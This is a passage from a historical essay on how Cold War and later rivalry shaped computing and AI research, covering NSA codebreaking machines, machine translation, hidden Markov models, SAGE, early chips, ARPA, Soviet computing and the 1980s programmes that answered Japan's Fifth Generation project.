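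The NSA took over this code-breaking work and continued to fund faster machines. In 1957 it began Project Lightning, a programme of about $25 million over five years to develop much faster circuits at IBM, other companies and universities. In 1962 IBM delivered Harvest, which it had built for the agency by extending Stretch, its most powerful scientific computer. An ordinary computer of the time fetched a new instruction for nearly every small step, but Harvest could set up one operation and run long streams of characters through it, comparing, looking up and counting as they passed. On one job it searched about seven million messages for some 7,000 words in under four hours.

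IBM built only one Harvest, and the NSA used it until 1976. Few other customers needed to search text on that scale, so Harvest had little direct effect on commercial computing. Stretch had more influence, because IBM reused many of its ideas in the System/360 computers it sold to businesses from the mid-1960s. But the main customer for Stretch was the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, so the NSA was only partly responsible for that influence.

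The NSA later bought supercomputers from Cray's own company, including an X-MP that it ran from 1983 to 1993. Weapons laboratories, weather forecasters and oil companies bought similar machines. By guaranteeing demand, the NSA probably helped the fastest machines arrive sooner, but nobody can tell from a list of purchases how large this effect was. The agency's influence on the direction of computing is clearer in Harvest, which processed streams of text, than in the Cray machines, which suited many kinds of calculation.

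### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Code-breaking also gave early AI research an approach to machine translation. In a 1949 memorandum, Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, proposed treating a Russian text as English in code. The Cold War gave officials a reason to fund this work, since the United States wanted to follow Soviet science and had far more Russian text than it could easily read.

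In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences. It used only 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had chosen the sentences to suit it. After the demonstration, the Central Intelligence Agency, the armed forces and the National Science Foundation spent about $20 million on machine translation over roughly a decade. Rivalry between states affected the direction of this research. Most American projects worked on translating Russian into English, whereas a commercial developer might have chosen the languages of larger trading partners.

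By 1964 the sponsors of machine translation research were disappointed enough to appoint the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It also found no shortage of translators. It recommended tools to help translators and long-term basic research on language, but the sponsors accepted its criticism more readily than its request for research. Most American funding for machine translation soon ended.

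By 1966 the US government had come to doubt that research on machine translation would help, although it still faced the Soviet threat and needed to read Russian. State rivalry may not sustain a field it helped start if the research fails to deliver, particularly if a cheaper method is available. Critics of ALPAC replied that it had judged a young technology mainly by the US government's needs at the time. Even after ALPAC's report, the US Air Force began using a Russian–English system called Systran in 1970, because its rough translations were good enough for readers who only wanted to know what a document was about.

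### Hidden Markov models and shared evaluations

A later idea from the code-breakers, the hidden Markov model, had more influence on AI. Leonard Baum and colleagues developed its mathematics in the 1960s at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit whose centre in Princeton worked on codes for the NSA. The model represents a process that moves through a series of hidden states, each of which produces something people can observe. In a cipher, the hidden states might be the settings of a machine and the observations the letters of a message. In speech, the hidden states are parts of words and the observations are measurements of sound.

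The model combines the probability that one state follows another with the probability that each state would produce what was observed. Suppose a listener has just heard an "s", and the next sound is unclear. A "p" would produce that sound with probability 0.2 and a "b" with probability 0.3, so "b" fits the sound better. But "p" follows "s" 10 percent of the time, and "b" follows it only 1 percent of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 for "p" and 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 for "b", so "p" is nearly seven times as likely.

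Baum's group also found a practical way to learn these probabilities from examples. Their method, now called the Baum–Welch algorithm, starts with a guess, uses it to estimate which hidden states produced the data, and recalculates the probabilities from those estimates. Each round makes the data at least as probable under the model as before. When researchers at the institute applied such a model with two hidden states to English text, it separated vowels from consonants without any instruction to do so.

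Unlike the builders of Colossus, Baum and his colleagues published their mathematics, beginning in 1966. James Baker had learned the method during a summer job at the institute, and in the early 1970s he used it at Carnegie Mellon University to build a speech recogniser called Dragon. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed similar statistical methods with the company's own money, hoping to sell dictation machines. Baker later co-founded Dragon Systems, which made the 1997 product for continuous speech.

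DARPA's computing office supported speech recognition from 1971 to 1976 and then largely withdrew. When the agency returned in the mid-1980s, it required research groups to take part in shared evaluations. Each group trained its system on the same recordings and then ran it on new ones, and the government's standards laboratory scored the results. The usual measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

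DARPA's shared tests let sponsors see real progress, which a staged demonstration might have faked, and let researchers find out quickly which methods worked. The tests favoured methods that improved automatically with more examples, and by the end of the 1980s hidden Markov models dominated speech recognition. DARPA therefore strongly influenced the direction of research. It probably increased the pace too, although computers were also becoming much faster and IBM was working on the problem for commercial reasons. A sponsor can also influence a field by providing data, as Chinese police forces later did through surveillance contracts with facial-recognition companies.

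Around 1990, members of IBM's speech group revived Weaver's idea of translating by treating one language as a coded form of another. They used mathematics from a code-breaking institute and learned translation probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French because Canada is bilingual. IBM and DARPA funded the work, and DARPA tested the results against other systems in the early 1990s.

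Hidden Markov models would probably have appeared without the Cold War code-breakers, since the Soviet mathematician Ruslan Stratonovich had worked out closely related methods by about 1960. Neural networks replaced hidden Markov models in speech recognition during the 2010s, but giving everyone the same data and scoring them on a hidden test is still common in AI research.

### The dispute over public cryptography

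Intelligence agencies also had a reason to slow research, because a good cipher available to the public could protect the people they wanted to spy on. In the 1970s, the NSA tried to influence the growing study of cryptography outside government, long before its reported request to AI companies in 2026.

The first dispute was over the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 for banks and other civilian users. IBM had designed it with advice from the NSA. Its secret key was 56 bits long, compared with 128 for an earlier IBM cipher. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. The Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated that a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in about 20 hours. They estimated that such a machine would cost $20 million, which was too much for most criminals but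 not for an intelligence agency. A Senate committee later found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that the shorter key was adequate.

The agency's advice also made the cipher stronger in one respect. IBM's designers had discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built the cipher to resist it. They kept the discovery secret at the NSA's request, which delayed public knowledge of the attack by about 15 years, until academics published it around 1990.

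In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Researchers at MIT soon followed with RSA, a practical system in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the intended recipient can read it. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, to warn that publishing or presenting such work might break arms export laws. Meyer said he was writing as a private citizen, and the NSA denied prompting the letter. Stanford's lawyers advised that Hellman's students could be in a weaker legal position than a professor, so Hellman presented their papers at a conference that autumn.

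The US government also used a patent law that lets it keep inventions secret. In 1978 it imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. After protests, it withdrew both orders within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then publicly argued for restraint in publishing, and in 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended, with Davida dissenting, that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Some researchers did, but the agency could not require it, and public research continued to grow.

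Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, devised essentially the same system as RSA in 1973, four years before the MIT group. GCHQ made no practical use of it and revealed the work only in 1997. By then companies were using the public version to protect purchases on the Internet.

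## Histories of military computing from 1945 to the 1970s

Code-breaking agencies kept their machines secret and often bought only one of each. The US armed forces also bought computers and components in larger numbers for other purposes, and their suppliers could sell much of the resulting technology to businesses. The National Research Council's chapter *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999) estimates that before 1960 the government paid for about three-quarters of the computer field, mainly because of the Cold War. Individual projects show more clearly what part rivalry with the Soviet Union played.

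### From flight simulator to air defence

The project that became SAGE, the air-defence network, began as a flight simulator for training pilots. In 1944 the US Navy wanted one simulator that could imitate any aircraft, so that it would not need a new one for each design. It gave the job to MIT, where a graduate student named Jay Forrester led the work. He first tried an analogue computer, which represented quantities by the movement of its parts, but it responded too slowly to a pilot's controls. In 1946, after hearing about ENIAC, he switched to a digital computer called Whirlwind.

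Most digital computers of the time were built for long scientific calculations that did not need immediate results. A simulator has to respond within a fraction of a second, and this speed was expensive. Flamm (1988), in *Military Roots*, reports that the planned cost rose from $875,000 for the original simulator to about $2.4 million for the digital version, Whirlwind. An ambitious computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, by comparison, cost about $650,000. For the 1949 fiscal year, MIT asked for almost $1.5 million for Whirlwind, about 80 percent of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics. The Navy provided $1.2 million that year and $750,000 the next. In 1950 a review panel concluded that Whirlwind had no suitable mission.

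In 1948 Forrester's group, which was building the Whirlwind computer, drew up a 15-year, $2 billion plan for using computers in air traffic control, missile guidance, logistics and military command. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began the next year. George Valley, an MIT physicist who was advising the Air Force on air defence, heard about Whirlwind and persuaded the Air Force to pay for it. The Navy had been planning to cut its annual support from $1.15 million to $250,000. In total, the Navy's research office spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million.

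Without the Soviet test, Whirlwind might have survived only as a modest university computer. Rivalry with the Soviet Union therefore explains much of the project's scale, but the idea of a real-time digital computer came from the earlier work on flight simulation.

The Air Force did not ask for a computerised defence either. Its commanders expected to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground. According to Noble, in *SAGE System*, President Truman approved the study that recommended SAGE over the Air Force's objections. Rozee (2015), in *The Air Force Goes Digital*, adds that many officers distrusted the digital system, and that a less advanced rival called ADIS fitted Air Force traditions better. According to the historian Paul Edwards, in a talk transcribed in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), civilian engineers taught the Air Force what computers could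 do, and their military funders steered them towards air defence.

Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, disputes the usual picture of SAGE as a rational answer to the Soviet threat. He applies a theory from organisational sociology in which problems and solutions arise separately and an organisation joins them when it gets the opportunity. Whirlwind fits this theory well, since Forrester had the computer before he had the problem. But the Soviet bomb still mattered, because Forrester had already spent two years proposing military uses for Whirlwind without finding anyone willing to pay for them on the scale of SAGE.

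### What SAGE passed on to commercial computers

In SAGE, radar stations sent digital readings over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer combined them into tracks of individual aircraft and displayed them on screens. Operators decided which aircraft were hostile and assigned fighters to them. The computer then radioed steering instructions to the fighters. Each centre had two computers, one working and one on standby, and Edwards puts total downtime at between one and ten hours a year, when many other computers were down for weeks.

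Such a system needed fast, reliable memory. The lack of it also delayed most other early computers, according to a contributor to SIGCIS, a mailing list for historians of computing. Forrester's solution was a grid of small magnetic rings, or cores. Each ring stored a one or a zero, depending on the direction of its magnetism. To change one ring, the computer sent half the necessary current along one row and half along one column, so only the ring where they crossed received enough to flip. A grid of 32 rows and 32 columns therefore held 1,024 digits but needed only 64 wires to select any one of them. To read a ring, the computer set it to zero. If the ring had held a one, it flipped and produced a small pulse in another wire, and the computer then wrote the one back.

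Whirlwind was using core memory throughout by 1953. Within five years, core memory had replaced every other type of main computer memory, and it remained dominant until the early 1970s. MIT earned $25 million in royalties from sales outside the government. An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at the electronics company RCA had explored similar ideas in 1949, the year Forrester began, so someone would probably have invented core memory without SAGE. The Air Force's main contribution was to pay MIT and IBM to turn the idea into a dependable product.

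IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million from them. At the project's peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on it. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35 percent in 1963. IBM used SAGE technology in SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964, which also had to keep shared information up to date for many distant users. SAGE also pioneered modems, which send computer data over telephone lines, and a light pen for pointing at objects on a screen. Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, founded Digital Equipment Corporation and said he had based the company entirely on Whirlwind's technology.

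The software needed even scarcer skills. The first operational program, in 1958, had about a quarter of a million lines. Edwards cites estimates that the 800 programmers who worked on SAGE at its peak were about a fifth of all the programmers in the world. Employing so many of them on air defence probably delayed some civilian projects. But by 1963 the System Development Corporation, which wrote the software, had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses. The company chose not to match higher salaries elsewhere because it saw itself partly as a university for programmers.

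### How well SAGE worked as a defence

In December 1955 the Air Force planned to build 46 SAGE direction centres for about $1.2 billion. Volmar found that it built only 22, and that five had closed by the time the last one opened in 1963. Estimates of the total cost run from $4 billion to $12 billion. The Soviet Union had invested in missiles, which SAGE could not stop, instead of a large bomber fleet. SAGE's centres were also above ground, where a missile could easily have destroyed them before any bombers arrived.

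SAGE might not have stopped a bomber attack. Edwards believes that an enemy could easily have jammed its radars, and that many of the tests were rigged to hide its faults. Les Earnest, who helped design the system, has long made the same complaint about jamming. *Effectiveness Controversy*, a page on an enthusiast's website, criticises him for giving no details but suggests he may be right, because the equipment that fed radar data to the computer automatically may have been worse than a trained operator at seeing through interference. Even in the Battle of Britain, which Edwards gives as the best historical record for an air defence, the defenders shot down only about 10 percent of the attackers, a rate that would let through about 90 of every 100 nuclear bombers.

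Other historians judge SAGE more favorably. Volmar quotes Thomas Hughes, who called it "a learning experience of surpassing influence", and discusses the history by Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith, who valued the technology and the engineers it produced. Volmar warns that Redmond and Smith wrote for the MITRE Corporation, which grew out of the project, and that nobody could have predicted most of these benefits when the Air Force approved the spending. His objection is a strong argument against SAGE as a purchase, but it matters less to the question of what drove computing. Whether or not SAGE could have stopped a raid, the Air Force funded the memory, software and training because it feared Soviet bombers.

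### Minuteman, Apollo and the first integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components and their connections in one piece of material. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor developed the idea separately in 1958 and 1959. Both companies were private, and Fairchild had started with venture capital. Early chips were too expensive for most customers. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many had cost more than $100 when the government was the only buyer.

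A first buyer can solve this problem because products get cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them. Suppose that a chip costs $100 to make once a manufacturer has made 10,000, that businesses will pay only $10, and that each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 30 percent. The cost falls to $10 after about six and a half doublings, at nearly 900,000 chips. Until then, the manufacturer needs a buyer who will pay more than businesses will.

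Designers of missiles and spacecraft could justify such prices because they badly needed to save weight and space. In 1962 NASA announced that the computer guiding its Apollo spacecraft to the moon would use Fairchild's chips, and the Air Force soon chose chips for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes the researcher Slomovic, who credits these two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* reproduces the government's share of US sales from a study edited by the economist Richard Nelson. In this table, purchases by other buyers are the total minus the government's purchases.

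| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Federal government ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government's share fell every year even though it kept buying more, because other customers increased their purchases faster. Prices fell steeply. The Computer History Museum's *1962* says that the Apollo computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, and by 1965 a manufacturer could buy some simple industrial circuits for a dollar. Scientific Data Systems introduced the first commercial computer with integrated circuits in 1964, and IBM did not introduce one until 1969.

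The exact shares are less certain than they appear in the table because the sources disagree. Electronics World attributed about 65 percent of 1964 sales to the military and 33 percent to industry, whereas Nelson's figures give the government 85 percent. The two sources may have classified purchases by NASA or government contractors differently. FedTech repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60 percent of all US chips by the mid-1960s. That is hard to reconcile with the prices, because 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each would cost only $4 million to $6 million, while the government spent $111 million on chips between 1962 and 1965. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user.

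On either set of figures, the government was the main customer for the first few years, when engineers still disagreed about whether chips were the best way to connect large numbers of components. Its orders probably made chips cheap some years earlier than they would otherwise have been. Both programmes grew out of rivalry with the Soviet Union, Minuteman as part of the arms race and Apollo as a contest for prestige that required a very small computer. Neither programme led to the invention of the chip, and commercial buyers were spending more than the government by 1967.

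### ARPA's computing office

ARPA, the research agency that the Pentagon created after Sputnik, paid for ideas instead of finished equipment. In 1961 President Kennedy called for better command and control, the systems leaders use to follow a conflict and direct their forces. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, responded in 1962 by opening the Information Processing Techniques Office, but he told it to work on basic problems in computing that might eventually help with command and control. Its budget was $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. Even if the office had received $23 million in all nine years, the total would have been less than half of what IBM earned from SAGE.

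The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of the office, wanted people to work with computers directly instead of handing in a stack of cards and waiting for results. Ruina was busy with missile defence and left him largely alone. Under Licklider and his successors, a programme manager with an idea had to convince only the head of the office and the head of ARPA, since proposals did not go to outside reviewers. The office gave large multi-year contracts to a few centres, mainly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. These contracts supported many of the first AI researchers and their students.

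Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970, shows how loosely the office interpreted its military purpose. Licklider justified it to the military as work on command and control, but he wanted time-sharing, and later said he had hoped for a new way of thinking about computing. About $1 million went to the AI group around Marvin Minsky. IBM would not modify its machines for the project, so MIT turned to General Electric. IBM and other manufacturers later adopted time-sharing, and by the mid-1970s almost every large computer on sale offered it. ARPA's money influenced the direction of commercial computing, although the idea it promoted was Licklider's and had no specifically military purpose.

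Political support for this freedom weakened during the Vietnam War. Students protested against military research on campus, and the cost of the war left the Pentagon less money for research. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the armed forces from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". Some managers expected that they would only have to rewrite their project descriptions. The law did not last long, but it encouraged officials to demand quicker results. By the early 1970s, more than half of the office's budget went to "exploratory development" instead of basic research. Defence funding for mathematics and computer science reached a 20-year low in 1975.

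George Heilmeier, who came from industry and ran ARPA from 1975 to 1977, pressed AI researchers in particular to produce something useful. Much of the basic research moved to the civilian National Science Foundation. The Soviet Union remained the main rival of the United States throughout this period, so rivalry alone cannot explain why ARPA gave researchers great freedom in the 1960s and much less in the 1970s. Domestic politics and the cost of the Vietnam War explain the change better. The tighter rules also had some benefits, since they encouraged the agency to try earlier ideas on a large scale, as it was already doing with the ARPANET.

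### Historians on military purposes

Historians disagree about how far the Cold War shaped what computers became. Edwards calls the US armed forces the "single most important driver" of digital computers from the early 1940s to the early 1960s, in a passage of his book *The Closed World* read aloud on The Cache Flush (2023), a podcast for programmers. In the book's opening chapter, *We Defend Every Place*, Edwards (1996) argues that strategy shaped computers "even at the level of design". His best evidence is the air-defense system SAGE. Its computers could almost never fail, because the nuclear alert never ended, and they had to respond immediately to bombers in flight. Commanders who wanted central control also needed networks and screens. After SAGE, the military began about 25 more command systems of this kind.

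Edwards also connects early AI to the military's wish to combine people and machines in a single system. The careers of ARPA's managers partly support him. Ivan Sutherland and Lawrence Roberts, two of the first four heads of ARPA's computing office, came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had developed the SAGE air defence system. Engineers could therefore carry ideas from air defence into research that had no stated military use.

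The National Research Council emphasises the researchers' freedom and rejects as a myth the idea that officials chose the problems and closely controlled the work. It points out that most of ARPA's programme managers were academics on short appointments. Even in SAGE, engineers at Lincoln Laboratory used money set aside for advanced research to build a very large core memory without asking the project's steering committee. The council adds that AT&T paid for most telephone research, for civilian reasons, and that the Cold War had little influence on it. The council's *Lessons from History* (1999), another chapter of the same work, concludes that federal support did not drive the computer industry by itself.

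Commercial demand is the strongest evidence against extending Edwards's account beyond the early 1960s. US sales of computers and related equipment rose from $1.5 billion in 1960 to $10.5 billion in 1970. IBM shipped more than 12,000 of its 1401, a small business computer, compared with the 56 machines it built for SAGE. In one of Edwards's own examples, the Air Force used sensors and computers from 1967 to 1972 to find and bomb trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. The computers were IBM 360/65s, a model from the company's commercial range, so the military was by then adapting technology that IBM had developed largely for business.

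Both accounts fit part of the evidence. The military had the most influence over the direction of computing when it ordered a specific system, such as SAGE or Minuteman, and less when it paid for open-ended research through ARPA. Its influence on the industry as a whole declined once businesses were buying computers in large numbers. This evidence doesn't show whether rivalry made computing advance faster. That would require a comparison with places where rivalry or military orders were missing, or where computing fell behind despite rivalry.

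### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union faced the same rivalry as the United States and was in the weaker position for much of the period. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kyiv had a small stored-program computer running in 1950, and his larger BESM was working in Moscow a few years later. Flamm lists BESM among the unofficial copies of the Princeton computer, whose designers published their plans, but accounts of Soviet computing usually credit Lebedev with an independent design. In a March 1961 test, a Soviet computer guided an interceptor that destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead.

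Soviet engineers could build an advanced machine when the military made it a priority, but the Soviet Union fell behind in producing reliable computers in large numbers, along with the disk drives, printers and software that made them useful. Separate ministries and institutes developed machines that could not run one another's programs. Factories had to meet production targets but had little reason to satisfy customers, and secrecy kept civilian designers from learning about military work. Western export controls made it harder to buy better components abroad.

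In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a new family of computers on IBM's System/360, largely so that it could use the huge number of programs written for IBM's machines. Lebedev was among those who opposed the decision. The first models appeared in the early 1970s, years after IBM announced the System/360 in 1964. Competition with the United States affected the direction of Soviet computing by leading Soviet planners to imitate a product that IBM had designed mainly for business customers.

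The Soviet case shows that strong rivalry was not enough to keep a country at the front of computing. It is weaker evidence of how much rivalry contributed to American computing, because the two countries also differed in wealth, economic system and access to foreign technology. The comparison does suggest that American military spending achieved more because it went to companies that could sell the results to other customers.

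### Business computers without military orders

J. Lyons and Company, which ran tea shops and bakeries in Britain, built a computer without a military order. In 1947 two of its managers visited the United States to study office methods and learned about electronic computers. Lyons then gave money to the University of Cambridge, which was building a computer called EDSAC, and made its own version for office work. In November 1951 the Lyons machine, LEO, began regularly calculating the value of the bakeries' output. It later handled the payroll, and Lyons set up a subsidiary to sell computers to other firms.

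The British catering company Lyons built LEO for its own office work, which shows that a business could find a use for computers without the Cold War and before SAGE existed. But LEO's technology had partly military origins. LEO was based on EDSAC, whose memory used a method that engineers had developed for wartime radar. EDSAC in turn followed the design of EDVAC, which the US Army had paid for. Without the Second World War, Lyons probably would not have had a working computer by 1951.

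In the United States, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had led the work on ENIAC, started a company in 1946 to sell computers to businesses. They struggled to find investors and customers, so to raise cash they agreed to build a small computer for the aircraft company Northrop for $100,000. It cost them $278,000, and in 1950 they sold their company to Remington Rand. The first of their UNIVAC computers went to the Census Bureau in 1951, and Remington Rand eventually built 46. The Census Bureau needed a computer to count Americans, regardless of competition with the Soviet Union. But the Air Force and Army also bought early UNIVACs, so military demand contributed to the machine's success.

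IBM's managers at first saw no commercial market for electronic computers. When the Korean War began, Thomas Watson Jr., the son of IBM's head, persuaded his father that government demand would support about twenty machines. IBM paid for the development itself and built 19 of the resulting 701, renting them for $20,000 a month when its other machines rented for about $300. UNIVAC was already attracting business customers when the first 701s appeared, and IBM hurried to catch up. Its cheaper 650, announced in 1953, sold more than a thousand and was the most commercial of its first computers, but IBM decided to produce it partly because its Washington office had promised to sell fifty to the government.

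## Histories of the 1980s programmes that answered Japan

By the early 1980s, American computer manufacturers worried far more about Japanese companies than Soviet ones, since Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade. In October 1981 the Japanese government announced that it would develop computers for AI. The United States and Britain soon had their own AI programmes. This is the closest historical case to the present one, because governments funded AI itself after a rival had announced an AI programme.

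### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, at a research institute it had set up with Japanese computer companies. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) describes it as a national project to develop highly innovative computers for the 1990s. MITI wanted machines that could reason from large stores of knowledge and understand ordinary language. It also wanted to answer the complaint that Japan exploited foreign research without adding to it. Its motives were therefore commercial, with an element of prestige, and had little to do with defence.

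The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer answers questions by proving things from them. Suppose a rule defines a person's grandchildren as the children of that person's children. To find Aiko's grandchildren, the computer first finds her children, Ben and Chie, and then looks up the children of each. Two processors can do these last two searches at the same time, so logic programming seemed well suited to parallel computers, which have many processors working at once. The planners wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, when a typical workstation made about 100,000.

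Logic programming proved harder to combine with parallel machines than the planners had hoped. An ordinary logic program that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. To keep many processors coordinated, the project's researchers used languages in which a processor could not go back once it had chosen a rule. This made the machines easier to run but gave up much of what had made logic programming attractive. The institute built five working parallel machines, along with a database system, a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. By then, ordinary commercial processors had become so fast that few customers had reason to buy specialised ones.

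The project had cost about ¥57 billion ($320 million) by the time it ended in 1994. IBM spent more than four times as much on research in 1982 alone.

| Programme | Who paid | Years | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | 1982–1994 | $320 million |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | US Department of Defense | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey Programme | British government and companies | 1984–1990 | £350 million |
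| MCC | US companies | 1983–2000 | $300 million in the first eight years |

### Alvey and MCC

Japan invited Britain to take part in its Fifth Generation project. A British delegation went to Tokyo in October 1981 and concluded that Britain would do better to imitate the project than to join it. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom then proposed a national programme covering chips, software engineering, AI and the ways people interact with computers. The government contributed about £200 million and companies about £150 million, mostly for joint projects between companies and universities.

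The Alvey Programme got British companies and universities used to working together, but it did little to make the country's computer industry more competitive. In 1990, as the programme was ending, the Japanese company Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 percent of ICL, Britain's largest computer manufacturer.

American companies responded with their own money. William Norris, who had co-founded ERA, a supplier to code-breakers, and now ran Control Data, called a meeting of industry leaders in early 1982. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that opened in 1983 with 19 member companies. Its first head was Bobby Inman, the former NSA director who had asked cryptographers to show restraint in publishing. Members chose which research programmes to support and had exclusive use of the resulting patents for three years. IBM and AT&T stayed out,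 possibly because they feared antitrust trouble.

MCC accepted no government funding for many years, so American firms responded to the Japanese government's announcement by paying for joint research themselves. They may have diverted some of that money from research they would otherwise have done alone. In AI, the consortium's best-known project was Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand as millions of rules and facts. MCC produced fourteen spin-off companies before it closed in 2000, but it did not create a new kind of computer.

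### Whether Japan caused the American programme

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest history of the US government's response. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before Roland and Shiman finished it. They never got all the records they asked for, but they interviewed most of the people involved and found many documents in former employees' attics and basements.

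Their account shows that the main ideas for the Strategic Computing Initiative predated the Japanese announcement. Robert Kahn took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget grow, because he wanted to reverse the cuts of the mid-1970s. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress. By 1982 the office's budget had recovered to $82 million, but Kahn wanted much more.

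In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for about $700 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In the next version, in May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the threat, but the proposed research was still in chips, parallel computers and AI. The choice of enemy therefore probably did not determine what was in the plan.

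DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think the Fifth Generation was a serious danger. He and Kahn visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper still used Japan to win over Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", he later said. He told Roland and Shiman that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument.

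Others genuinely feared Japan. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, had been warning company presidents and officials about Japan since he learned of the project. In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. That April a senior congressional staff member told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should spend much more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year. Congress approved the programme in December.

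Japan therefore helps explain why Congress agreed so readily to new money, but much less about what the money was for. Roland and Shiman attribute the programme to four causes: Kahn's technical plans, President Reagan's military build-up against the Soviet Union, the Japanese announcement, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They decline to guess what would have happened without Japan. DARPA's computing budget was already growing before 1981, so it would probably have kept growing, though by less.

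Cooper asked Congress for money to meet a Japanese threat that he privately doubted. A historian with only his public testimony would overestimate how much fear of Japan influenced DARPA. During the missile gap, by contrast, American officials overestimated the Soviet Union partly because their intelligence was poor.

### Military goals against open research

Kahn wanted to fund research across the whole field and see what became possible. Cooper thought Congress would never fund that and insisted on military products with deadlines. The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for critical problems in defence. It named three products: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle-management software for the Navy. DARPA chose them to appeal to the armed services, according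 to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The plan for the vehicle shows how far these goals were from existing technology. The vehicle was to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, carry out a reconnaissance mission and report back. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist by applying written rules) with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems managed 50 to 100 a second. Vision alone would require a computer that could process 10 to 100 billion instructions a second and was small enough to fit in the vehicle. Ordinary computers processed 30 to 40 million, so the vehicle's computer had to be at least 250 times as fast.

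The vehicle's engineers had to start work before researchers had produced any of this. They would miss their deadlines if they waited for better vision software, but the vehicle would do little to advance research if they used what they could already buy. Kahn compared the demand for a schedule to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe beforehand what they would find. Cooper replied that Congress needed some way to judge whether it was getting value for money. The plan included a diagram of Kahn's research and a timetable of Cooper's products, and Roland and Shiman conclude that nobody ever reconciled the two.

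The results were best where the military goal matched what the technology could already do. The Navy's programs were for planning and scheduling, which suited expert systems, and the Navy tested early versions at its Pacific headquarters. By 1987 one of them did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours. The Army's vehicle passed obstacle-avoidance tests that year, but computer vision improved much more slowly than the plan required, and DARPA cancelled the project. It also cancelled the pilot's assistant, after the work had produced some useful components.

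Funding for basic research grew despite the fixed goals, though its share of the total fell. According to the National Research Council's history, federal spending on AI, including the Strategic Computing Initiative, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Applied research's share rose from 58 to 69 percent, while DARPA's spending on basic AI research rose from about $22 million to $36 million. Applied research also grew faster than basic research outside the initiative, so the military products only partly explain the shift.

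### What happened when funding fell

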